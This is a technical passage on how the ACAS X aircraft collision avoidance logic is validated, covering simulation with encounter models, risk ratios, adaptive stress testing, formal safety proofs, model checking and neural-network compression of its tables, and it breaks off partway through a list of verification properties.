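An encounter model usually has two such networks. The first describes the situation at the start of the encounter. The second, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probability of each change from one time step to the next. To create an encounter, a program draws a starting situation from the first network and then steps forward with the second until both aircraft have complete flight paths.

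Aircraft in contact with air traffic control need a correlated model, which samples both flight paths together, because a controller who sees a conflict will often move one aircraft in response to the other. An uncorrelated model, which samples each path separately and then combines the two, suits aircraft flying by visual rules with nobody coordinating them. Researchers have built uncorrelated models for aircraft such as small drones, air ambulance helicopters, gliders and balloons. New types such as air taxis have little traffic to record, so researchers have to rely on expert judgement.

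The model used to compute the logic table is much cruder than the simulation model, to keep the table small. In it, intruders accelerate at random and level off only by chance, whereas many aircraft in the radar data level off because a controller told them to. The simulation model can be more detailed because it only has to produce one encounter at a time.

*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raises the concern that the optimisation model may not represent the real world adequately. If engineers tested the logic on the same model, they could not detect its false assumptions. Testing on a separate model fitted to radar data can reveal them, unless that model makes the same mistakes.

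### Counting rare events

If an NMAC has probability p in each encounter, n simulated encounters will produce about np of them, give or take the square root of np. The relative error e is therefore about 1/√(np), which gives the number of runs needed:

n ≈ 1/(p e²)

Estimating a probability of 0.0001 with an error of 10% takes a million runs, which produce about 100 near mid-air collisions (NMACs), give or take 10. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. For a probability of one in a billion, the same 10% error would take 100 billion runs.

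Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed. The program draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur in traffic and gives each one less weight to compensate. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, that a tenth of these end in an NMAC, and that no others do. The NMAC probability is then 0.0001. If half the encounters the program draws are dangerous, that is 500 times the rate in traffic, so each NMAC counts as 1/500 of an event. About 5% of runs end in an NMAC, and 5% divided by 500 is again 0.0001. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 1,900 runs instead of a million.

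The saving depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose that an NMAC can also occur, very rarely, in an ordinary encounter. The program now draws ordinary encounters half as often as it should, so each NMAC in one counts as two events, as much as 1,000 NMACs in dangerous encounters. A single one in 1,900 runs would raise the estimate more than tenfold. If none occurred, the estimate would be too low, and the results would not show the error.

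The cross-entropy method finds a good sampling distribution in rounds. In each round, the program draws a batch of encounters, picks out those in which the aircraft came closest, and refits the distribution to make similar encounters more likely. After several rounds, NMACs are common, and the program uses weighted samples from the final distribution for the estimate. The method can still miss a kind of dangerous encounter that was absent from the early batches.

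Comparing two systems takes fewer runs if both face the same encounters, because only the encounters that one system resolves and the other does not then affect the comparison. Even so, some comparisons need too many runs to be practical. EUROCONTROL estimated that reliably comparing TCAS II and ACAS Xa above 30,000 ft, where little of the risk lies, would take about 420 million encounters. Its actual safety study used about 140 million simulations, counting every combination of encounter and system behaviour, and ran for three months on cloud computers.

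Altimeter errors add a further complication. The standards require these errors to stay within 135 ft at sea level and 285 ft at 40,000 ft, 99.7% of the time. Two aircraft whose altimeters put them 150 ft apart may therefore be within 100 ft of each other. Analysts calculate the probability of this for each encounter and add up the probabilities instead of counting each encounter as 0 or 1. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, write the risk ratio as

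Risk ratio = Σ wᵢ P(NMAC with the system)ᵢ / Σ wᵢ P(NMAC without it)ᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of encounter i. ICAO's limits for a system equivalent to TCAS are 0.18 against unequipped intruders and 0.04 against equipped ones. The 2022 study tested whether air taxis could avoid collisions by changing speed alone, without leaving their assigned routes. The speed logic missed both limits, and its risk ratios were 6 to 69 times those of logics that turn, climb or descend. One reason is that slowing down can only delay a head-on collision.

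### Collisions that the system causes

A risk ratio combines two kinds of failure. Suppose 100 NMACs would happen without a system, 10 of them still happen with it, and 2 new ones occur in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. The risk ratio is 0.12, of which 0.10 is unresolved risk and 0.02 is induced risk. Engineers usually examine induced NMACs more closely because they would not have happened without the system.

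Altimeter error makes unresolved and induced risk harder to distinguish. Suppose the altimeters show two aircraft 60 ft apart and an advisory increases this to 330 ft. An NMAC is still possible if the altimeters' combined error is between 230 and 430 ft in the wrong direction. But with an error that large, the aircraft would have passed at least 170 ft apart if neither had manoeuvred. Strictly speaking, all the remaining risk is therefore induced, even though the advisory was the right one given the information available. EUROCONTROL classifies such risk as unresolved unless the advisory made the aircraft cross in altitude, so induced risk figures are comparable only between studies that use the same definition.

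### Fifteen months of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how engineers used these measurements to set the costs for ACAS Xa. They produced nine versions of the logic in fifteen months. They compared each one with TCAS, ranked the areas where the new logic fell short, and worked out which costs to change. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

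They estimated safety with the US encounter model. To measure needless alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded around 21 busy airport areas. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually, looking for advisories that a pilot would find strange.

All nine versions had a much lower risk ratio than TCAS, so the engineers spent most of their effort making the advisories acceptable. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The engineers increased the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second reversal infinite.

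The first three versions also issued climb and descend instructions more often than TCAS did, although they alerted less often overall. The engineers responded by raising the general cost of an alert and adding a cost that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical rates. Later versions replaced many climbs and descents with instructions to level off or limit the vertical rate, which disturb a flight less.

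The final version improved on TCAS in most respects:

| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 59% lower (1.48% instead of 3.60%) |
| Induced part | 50% lower (0.81% instead of 1.62%) |
| Unresolved part | 66% lower (0.67% instead of 1.90%) |
| All alerts | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive alerts (climb or descend) | 28% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened advisories | 6% more |

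(The paper's main text puts the reduction in all alerts at 50%, while its abstract and summary table have 59%.)

Much of the reduction comes from encounters in which an aircraft under air traffic control passes 500 ft above or below one flying visually. Such passes are common in the United States and accounted for about half of recorded TCAS alerts around airports. When both aircraft are level and 500 ft apart, TCAS always alerts, whereas the tuned logic does not. Strengthened advisories increased because ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory that should work and strengthens it if necessary. TCAS often starts with a strong advisory and then relaxes it, which it did more than 9,200 times in the replayed encounters, compared with 14 for ACAS X.

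These figures probably overstate the new system's advantage. The engineers tuned the logic on the same kinds of encounters they used to score it. The recordings also came from a programme that monitors TCAS alerts, so they would include few cases where only ACAS X alerts. Still, the safety comparison is more realistic than the early one, which drew its encounters from the optimisation model.

Tuning by hand is slow because each change to the costs requires another round of simulations. Engineers can speed it up with a surrogate model, a quick approximation that predicts the safety and alert figures for a given set of costs. They then run full simulations only for the most promising sets.

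### The standardised version in European traffic

EUROCONTROL evaluated ACAS Xa with its first post-standard change, the version covered by the US equipment approval standard. Its analysts wrote their own implementation and used European traffic, so the evaluation is a useful check on the developers' results. It was only partly independent because EUROCONTROL's encounter model follows the design of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's, and the laboratory's staff checked samples of the EUROCONTROL model's output.

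| Measure | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters, pilots respond | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot does not respond | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 ft | 0.36% | 0.40% to 0.46% |
| Advisories in 12 million flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that trigger a corrective advisory | 97% | 85% |
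| Deviations of over 300 ft, unequipped intruder | 71 | 99 |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure applies to intruders that broadcast their satellite-derived position over a system called ADS-B, which ACAS Xa can use to track them more accurately.

The later study also found a large reduction in alerts, about 60%, but the reduction in risk was 16% to 24%, far less than the 59% found in the 2013 study. The difference has no single obvious cause, because the two studies used different traffic and different versions of the logic. For an airline whose pilots follow their advisories, the reduction in needless alerts is a more certain benefit than the reduction in risk.

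Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, ACAS Xa performed slightly worse than TCAS II when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, though the risk ratio in this band is very low for both systems. EUROCONTROL traced the difference to vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or both descend. ACAS Xa sometimes issued a level-off advisory that took the aircraft through the other's altitude. In all the very close encounters without an advisory, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety from the missing advisories.

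The evaluation used thresholds from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, which had also tested successive versions of ACAS Xa during development. ACAS Xa met seven of the ten most important criteria at least in part and missed two at least in part. On the tenth, it did not differ significantly from TCAS II. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting the system in Europe and monitoring it closely from its introduction.

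### Pilots who do not follow the advisory

The main risk ratios assume that pilots respond as instructed. EUROCONTROL estimates that Europe would have a mid-air collision about every 3 years without TCAS II and every 10 years with it. That is a risk ratio of about 30%, much higher than the 4.9% in simulation. Unresponsive pilots probably explain part of the gap.

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, collects the results of several studies of how pilots respond to advisories. In about 81,000 encounters near 20 large US airports, crews followed 62% of initial climb or descend advisories. In a European sample, crews had ignored or opposed 27% of such advisories eight seconds after they began. In the pilot model of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, which assumes a 1-in-6 chance of a response each second,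 only about 3% of pilots would not have responded after 20 seconds. Crews may respond more reliably when the danger is real. In a survey of pilots, the most common reason for not following an advisory was that the crew could see the other aircraft.

Validation studies usually allow for unresponsive pilots by combining the results of two simulations. If R is the proportion of pilots who respond, the estimated risk is R times the risk when both crews respond plus (1 − R) times the risk when one does not. In the altitude band where ACAS Xa did worse, its risk ratio with responsive pilots is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than that of TCAS II. With one unresponsive pilot, it is 1.8 points lower, according to EUROCONTROL's figure for all altitudes. ACAS Xa is therefore safer overall if more than about 1 pilot in 18 does not respond. With R at 90%, the combined risk ratio is 0.71% for TCAS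 II and 0.62% for ACAS Xa, and over half of the TCAS II figure comes from the 10% of pilots who do not respond.

This calculation assumes that a pilot follows either every advisory in an encounter, with standard timing, or none of them. It also leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. The NLR study instead repeated each encounter many times with random sensor errors and varying pilot responses. It found that the usual estimates of NMAC probability were often too low, and that the error was consistently larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. The advantage of ACAS Xa may therefore be smaller than the usual method indicates. The study used a development version of ACAS Xa and a limited set of artificial encounters, so it does not give a corrected figure for the standardised system. It also found that unresponsive pilots added much more risk than the choice between the two systems.

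### Flight tests

Flight tests are too few, and too carefully controlled, to measure collision risk. Developers use them to check the simulation and to find problems that it leaves out. During two major test campaigns for ACAS Xa, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, always keeping a safe distance. Even if these had been random encounters with no failures, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1%. According to Katz and colleagues, the team used the data to update the simulation tools. Pilots also gave feedback on the alerts, and the flights revealed several performance problems for the developers to fix.

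Pilots then flew with ACAS Xa for nine months in airline-style operation across the United States, on unscripted flights in ordinary traffic. This evaluation led to changes in the traffic advisory logic and adjustments to the tracker. A similar programme for TCAS in the 1980s had found surveillance problems and led to raising the altitude below which the system does not alert.

Tracking faults are a particular reason to conduct flight trials. EUROCONTROL notes that simulations of the decision logic represent billions of flight hours, while tests of the surveillance and tracking module cover only tens of thousands, many of them from flight trials. Two recent surveillance faults in TCAS II equipment reached service despite careful testing and took more than a year to find and correct.

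### When the encounter model is wrong

A good simulation can reveal when an error in the optimisation model has made the logic worse. But if the encounter model is wrong, the risk ratio will be wrong too, and running more simulations on the same model will not correct it.

Suppose, for example, that vertical chases make up 5% of the NMACs that would happen without a system, and that the system has a risk ratio of 40% in these and 2% in everything else. The overall ratio is 3.9%, and vertical chases account for more than half of it. If the recordings contained few chases and their share in the model were only 1%, the calculated ratio would be 2.4%. If the true share were 10%, the true ratio would be 5.8%. Tuning can make such an error worse, because engineers adjust the costs to suit the encounters that the model produces most often.

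An average can also hide an important fix. TCAS II version 7.1 corrected the reversal fault that contributed to the Überlingen collision, but in simulations by Espindle and colleagues with both pilots responding, the risk ratio was 1.61% for version 7.0 and 1.59% for version 7.1. The difference is small because the fault matters mainly in vertical chases where one crew does not follow its advisory. EUROCONTROL built a separate model containing only vertical chases to study this case, and in that model ACAS Xa had about 70% less risk than TCAS II.

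Radar recordings of aircraft that already carry TCAS introduce another distortion. If a crew followed an advisory, the recorded track includes the escape manoeuvre, and a model fitted to that track will generate encounters that are partly resolved before the simulated system acts. Where the radar data recorded an advisory, EUROCONTROL's analysts removed its effect.

Traffic also changes after the recordings end. The previous European safety model used data from before 2007 and allowed each aircraft one turn and one vertical acceleration per encounter. Since then, controllers at Maastricht have seen aircraft cruise higher and descend more slowly, and the number of navigation points in their system has grown from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years. The newer model, based mainly on recordings from 2015 and 2016, will also become outdated.

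EUROCONTROL puts the accuracy of its risk ratios at about 0.1 percentage points, but warns that one unmodelled type of encounter could change the assessment of a whole system. Engineers therefore also simulate encounters designed to be difficult, even if these are rare in real traffic, and use search methods such as adaptive stress testing to find failures that random sampling would miss.

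## Searching the optimised table for failures and proving what it does

A risk ratio is an average, so it doesn't show where in the logic table the remaining failures lie. Nor can engineers find them by reading the table. In run 13, a prototype of ACAS Xa, the grid has 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. (The aircraft stores far fewer numbers, because it looks up the horizontal timing in a table of about 700,000 points and the vertical costs in another of about 38 million.)

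A smaller table would be almost as hard to judge. An engineer can ask why TCAS II has a certain rule, but the only explanation for a cost of 0.31 for a climb is the whole calculation that produced it. A single entry also doesn't determine how an encounter ends, because each later lookup depends on how both pilots flew after the previous one. Software testers usually try to run every path through a program at least once. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of testing hopelessly insufficient for ACAS X, because most of the system's crucial decisions come from averaging numbers in the table.

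Researchers have therefore tried three other methods: searching a simulator for likely failures, proving where each advisory is safe, and calculating the probability of failure from every state of a simplified model.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search for failures as a decision problem much like the one that produced the table. Here the collision avoidance system is fixed, and a search program tries to cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC) by choosing the pilots' actions. Almost any system fails if pilots can do anything, so the program looks for the most probable sequence of actions that ends in an NMAC.

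Each simulated encounter lasts up to 50 steps of one second. At every step the simulator draws the pilots' intended manoeuvres from an encounter model, and the program receives a reward:

- During the encounter, the reward is the logarithm of the probability density of the manoeuvres drawn.
- If the encounter ends in an NMAC, the program receives a large fixed bonus.
- If it ends without one, the program receives a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft.

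Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing encounter has the highest total. If one failing encounter has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 and another has 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the products are 0.025 and 0.020, so the first scores higher. The distance penalty guides the search towards failures before it has found any, because an encounter in which the aircraft miss each other by 600 ft scores higher than one in which they miss by 3,000 ft.

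The FAA supplied the prototype as compiled software whose internal memory the program could not read or set. Instead, the program chose the seed of the random number generator at each step. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the program could return to any earlier moment by replaying the encounter from the start.

The search itself uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in game-playing programs. The tree records the moments the program has visited and the seeds it has tried at each. At a known moment, the program either tries a new seed or reuses the one with the highest value of

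Q + c √(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the moment, n is the number of times the program has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials, so the program doesn't settle too early on the first promising one. When it reaches a new moment, it adds this to the tree, finishes the encounter with random seeds, and updates the averages along the path. After 2,000 such rounds it returns the best encounter it has seen.

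### What the search found

Lee and colleagues searched from 100 two-aircraft starting situations with run 13 on both aircraft, and found an NMAC in 18 of them. They chose starts that were likely to lead to an NMAC and the program then steered the pilots towards one, so 18 in 100 is not a failure rate. Random simulation with the same computing time found no NMACs.

In one of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had told one pilot to climb but before that pilot responded. The pilot's aircraft was then below the other, so the climb led towards it. The system reversed its advice too late, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. Other failures involved unusually tight turns, pilots who at first manoeuvred against their advisory, or a level aircraft that suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Most occurred only when several of these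 factors combined.

Searches with three aircraft heading for the same point found an NMAC in 25 of 100 starts. Some of these exposed a weakness in coordination. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs, so one may receive "do not climb" from a second aircraft and "do not descend" from a third. Normally only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others pass above and below. In these encounters all three received conflicting messages, and the system commanded them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they gained no separation. The developers already knew of the problem, and the teams for both TCAS and ACAS X were working on it.

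A variant of the method searches for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators from the same seeds, rewarding an NMAC in the first and penalising one in the second. Lee and colleagues used it to compare run 15, a later ACAS X prototype, with TCAS II version 7.1, keeping the ten highest-scoring encounters from each of 2,700 starts. Of these 27,000 encounters, 28 were ones in which only ACAS X failed, and those 28 came from 10 starts. With the roles reversed, only TCAS II failed in 39 encounters, from 22 starts.

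Several of the ACAS X failures involved an aircraft climbing or descending at more than 4,000 ft per minute. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS II to avoid needless advisories, and at such rates a pilot may not have time to level off. In several of the TCAS II failures, the system reversed its advice around the time the aircraft crossed in altitude, and the delayed responses brought them back together.

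ACAS X did better than TCAS II both in the counts and in ordinary simulation, where the same prototype had a 17% lower NMAC probability over 75 million encounters. The counts are weak evidence by themselves, since encounters from the same start tend to resemble each other. Once the two systems give different advice, the same seeds can also produce different pilot manoeuvres, so the two simulations may differ in more than the system used.

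Lee and colleagues judged all 28 ACAS X failures to be operationally rare. That is a fair reason not to retune the logic for each one, because earlier alerts would disturb many more ordinary flights, but the judgement depends on how well the encounter model describes real pilots. The simulator omitted traffic advisories, which should make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft even rarer. It also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always respond on time, so the search could not find failures caused by noisy tracking or a slow crew. A search that finds no failure from a given starting condition does not show that the condition is safe.

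### Proving where an advisory is safe

Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues obtained guarantees by starting from the advisories instead of the table. For each advisory, they defined a safe region, the set of situations from which no permitted motion leads to an NMAC.

Suppose two level aircraft are flying head-on, 10,500 ft apart and closing at 500 ft per second, and the ownship's pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second. The aircraft will come within 500 ft horizontally after 20 seconds. A pilot who responds immediately, with the minimum acceleration of a quarter of gravity, will climb 461 ft in that time (500 ft minus 39 ft lost while the climb rate builds up). The advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 361 ft above the ownship's starting altitude, because the ownship will then pass more than 100 ft over it. An intruder far above is never in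 the safe region, because the advisory sets only a minimum rate and the pilot may climb faster.

If the pilot may take three seconds to respond, and may accelerate downwards at up to a third of gravity in the meantime, the region shrinks considerably. The guaranteed climb falls to 173 ft and the limit to 73 ft.

For a climb advisory and a level intruder, the general condition is that at every future time t

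|r − vt| > 500 ft  or  h < H(t) − 100 ft

where r is the horizontal distance, v the closing speed, h the intruder's height relative to the ownship now, and H(t) the lowest height the ownship can have reached by time t. The condition for a descent is the mirror image.

The proof treats the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. On each pass through a loop, the collision avoidance system either keeps its current advisory or issues another whose safe region contains the present situation. The pilot chooses any permitted acceleration, and the aircraft move according to their equations of motion. The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover that checks each logical step, to prove that no NMAC can occur no matter how many times the loop repeats. An arithmetic test of the current situation can therefore replace a simulation of every possible future.

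The condition above refers to every future time, which is convenient for a proof but slow to evaluate billions of times. The researchers therefore derived explicit formulas for the boundary of each region by hand and proved them equivalent to the original condition. This took hundreds of hours of human interaction with the prover, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for deriving the explicit form automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same example because the original team also had to transfer the safety result from one form of the model to the other by hand.

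The guarantee assumes a single intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision avoidance system. It also assumes that the ownship doesn't turn, that the system knows all positions and speeds exactly, and that the pilot complies within the stated delay. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later criticised such severe restrictions on the intruder and modelled the encounter as a game.

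### Comparing the table with the proof

To apply the proof to ACAS X, someone must check whether the table's advisories fall within the safe regions. In an initial check, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues tested 4,461,600 head-on situations in run 12, from July 2014. The table's advisory failed the check in 44,306 of them, or 1.0%. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to work, and in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been safe.

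The researchers checked the whole grid for run 13. They reported that, with a pilot delay of three seconds, 97.7% of the 648.6 billion states were either safe or could not be made safe by any advisory. They counted the other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion states, as counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the test although another would have passed.

These percentages overstate the agreement. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports almost the same number of counterexamples, 15.0 billion, for a check limited to the 196 billion states with no previous advisory. The table's advisory was safe in about 86% of those states and a counterexample in 8%, and no advisory was safe in the remaining 6%. None of these figures is a probability of failure in flight, because the grid gives very rare situations the same weight as common ones.

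In one counterexample from run 13, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing head-on at 180 ft per second. The intruder is 1,200 ft above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft per minute, while the ownship is climbing at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft cross in altitude after 12 seconds, when they are still 1,840 ft apart horizontally. By the time they pass, about 22 seconds from the start, the ownship is more than 1,000 ft above the intruder.

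The table's advisory was "do not climb". A pilot who follows it at once climbs 155 ft before levelling off after about six seconds. The intruder keeps descending and passes 67 ft below, so the advisory causes an NMAC. When the developers inspected the table, they traced the fault largely to inaccurate estimates of the horizontal timing and began to improve that part of the system. They had already found a similar case through simulation and planned to correct it in a later version.

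Many other counterexamples were less useful. The test rejected any first advisory that would not remain safe if the pilot followed it forever. The developers objected that this was too restrictive, because ACAS X often strengthens its advice later. When the team ran many of the flagged situations through the full system, later advisories resolved them.

The researchers accepted the objection and proved a second theorem. It calls an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. To test this, they calculate the lowest and highest paths the ownship could have followed by the time the pilot responds to a second advisory. They then check whether the strongest further advisory in the same direction would be enough from the lowest path (for a climb), or the strongest reversal from the highest. This reduced the number of counterexamples at least sixteenfold:

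| Check | States checked | Another advisory would have passed | No advisory passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12, head-on, immediate response | 4.46 million | 32,782 (0.7%) | 11,524 (0.3%) |
| Run 13, no previous advisory, 3-second delay | 196 billion | 15.0 billion (8%) | 11.6 billion (6%) |
| Run 13, later corrections allowed | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million (at most 0.14%) | 11.0 to 14.2 billion (about 2%) |

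The ranges in the last row come from 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. Checking them all took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

The remaining counterexamples deserve more attention because the system may be unable to correct its advice afterwards. In one, the intruder is 1,500 ft away and 300 ft above the ownship, and the two are closing slowly at 90 ft per second. The ownship is descending at 2,000 ft per minute and the intruder at 3,000. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent advisory, 2,500 ft per minute, is too slow to stay below the intruder, and by the time the pilot could respond to a reversal, it would be too late to climb past. An initial advisory of "do not descend" or a climb would have passed the test.

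Some flagged states are so extreme that they hardly matter. In one, the ownship is climbing at 10,000 ft per minute while the aircraft close at about 1,400 knots, much faster than two airliners meeting head-on. If no advisory would pass in a state, failure there is not evidence against the one shown. It could still be evidence of an earlier mistake if the table had let the aircraft drift into that state, and the second theorem is designed to catch such mistakes. But neither check calculates how often an aircraft would reach a given state.

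The tests can also raise false alarms, because the researchers proved only that an advisory within its region is safe. An advisory outside its region may also be safe. For example, the second test requires a single follow-up advisory that works for every path the pilot might take, whereas ACAS X can select its follow-up after detecting which path the pilot has taken.

More seriously, the researchers checked only the grid points. Between grid points, the system averages the surrounding costs, and the lowest-cost advisory may not have the lowest cost at any of those points. Suppose a climb costs 0 at one point and 10 at the next, a descent costs 10 and 0, and levelling off costs 4 at both. Halfway between, climbing and descending each cost 5, so the system chooses to level off. The researchers called their comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification. The comparison also left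 out the costs that ACAS X adds in flight, including those for coordination.

They shared the counterexamples with the developers to use in stress tests, and discussed three ways of building the safe regions into ACAS X: adding a penalty during optimisation, replacing unsafe advisories in flight, or adding an online cost. The regions do not depend on any particular version of the table, so other researchers can reuse them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) reused them in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* to check neural networks.

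### Calculating a probability for every state

Probabilistic model checking asks how likely a failure is under a given model and calculates the answer without sampling. Once the table is fixed, it determines the advisory in every state, which turns the Markov decision process into a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. The probability of an NMAC from state s with k seconds left is then

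Pₖ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · Pₖ₋₁(s′)

where π(s) is the advisory the table selects and T is the probability of moving to state s′. This is the Bellman recursion without the costs or the choice of the cheapest action.

von Essen and Giannakopoulou, in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied the approach to a model based on an early published design of the logic, and found that existing tools for probabilistic analysis fell short. They calculated the probabilities of several undesirable events. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016) describes an efficient way to find both the probability of an event and the likeliest sequence of states leading to it, for all states in a model of flight and ACAS X.

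Adaptive stress testing also looks for the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure. Model checking finds this sequence exactly, but only in a simplified model with a finite number of states. Stress testing can use a detailed simulator and the real software, but it covers one starting situation at a time and may miss the most likely failure. Unlike the safe-region proofs, model checking can distinguish unlikely dangers from common ones. However, its probabilities are only as accurate as the model's assumptions about pilots and intruders, whereas the proofs cover every motion their assumptions allow, even very unlikely ones.

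Jeannin and colleagues object that von Essen and Giannakopoulou's analysis shares many of the assumptions used to design ACAS X, including the division of continuous flight into discrete steps, so it could miss errors in those assumptions. Engineers would also have to repeat the whole analysis for each new version, whereas Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions stay valid and only have to be compared with the new version. This difference matters because all these studies examined prototypes, or models of them, rather than the table standardised in 2018.

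## Compressing the table into neural networks and checking their outputs

The table for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu is too large for many aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the full result of the optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the costs change smoothly, but that still leaves 120 million situations with five costs each, or more than 2 GB. Modern hardware can hold this easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted something that would run on older computers. They judged that anything under 120 MB would do.

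Simple approximations of the table worked badly. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about as large as the spread of the costs. Decision trees, which estimate a cost through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations when limited to 100 MB. A neural network with about 600,000 weights gave a different advisory in 2% of situations and took up 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

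### Training a network to keep the table's choices

Training usually minimises the squared difference between the network's costs and the table's. This is a poor target when two advisories have nearly the same cost. Suppose the table gives a left turn a cost of 1.0 and a right turn 1.2, so the left turn is chosen. Network outputs of 1.15 and 1.05 are each off by 0.15, as are outputs of 0.85 and 1.35, but only the first pair reverses the choice.

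Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which adds an extra penalty when the network underrates the table's best advisory or overrates another. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% with the ordinary loss to 90–94%. The network disagrees with the table 2% of the time overall, but more often when the table advises a turn.

The single large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, too slow for a system that may have to evaluate hundreds of situations a second with 30 intruders nearby. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Only one network runs for each situation, and together they were 3% faster than the table.

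These networks have six hidden layers of 45 units, while the prototype networks from a year earlier have six of 50. Each network takes the five remaining variables of the horizontal logic (the intruder's position and heading, and the two speeds) and outputs five costs.

The first array of small networks was noticeably less safe than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters it had 25% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs), and two changes to the training removed the difference:

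| Logic | NMACs per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With an interrupted alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First 45 networks | 185 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Sudden penalty removed from the training data | 156 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Online costs also considered in training | 145 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first change concerned a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. Because a network computes a continuous function, it approximates the penalty's abrupt start poorly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it back to the network's output.

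The second change was to add the online costs, which ACAS X applies in flight, before working out which advisory the loss should favour. This solved a problem with the asymmetric loss, which had widened the gap between the best advisory and the next best so much that the online costs were often too small to change the choice.

Julian and colleagues conclude that the final networks outperform the table on everything except reversals. On safety, the evidence suggests only that they are about as good as the table. The counts differ by 21 NMACs out of nearly 1,500, and chance alone would move each count by almost 40 if the two sets of encounters were independent. A network could still outperform the table it imitates, because this version of the table uses the costs at the nearest grid point, while the network's output changes smoothly between points. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted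 seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided an NMAC.

### Networks in approved equipment

Approved units probably don't carry such a network. In a 2026 trade article, *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Bianco writes that onboard implementations of ACAS X compress the tables with deep neural networks. But Bianco cites no product, standard or approval document for this, and the technical literature suggests otherwise. The article is mainly about ACAS Xa, whose vertical tables are much smaller. According to Julian and colleagues, a simpler method that exploits repeated values was adequate for those tables. They also called the use of neural networks in certified avionics "unprecedented" a month after the ACAS Xa standard was complete. The verification studies that Bianco mentions concern ACAS Xu, where the networks were research prototypes.

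The article most likely confuses the standardised tables with this research. Only a manufacturer's approval documents could settle the question for a particular unit.

### Writing a property as bounds and a condition

Comparing a network with the table checks it only at the grid points. Open-loop verification also covers the situations in between, by checking whether the network's output meets a stated condition for every input within stated bounds. It considers each decision separately, without modelling what the aircraft does next.

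Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, published ten such properties for the prototype networks. Property 3 requires the networks to alert when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its input bounds are

- distance: 1,500 to 1,800 ft
- bearing from the ownship's nose: −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees either side)
- angle between the headings: at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on
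- ownship speed: at least 980 ft per second
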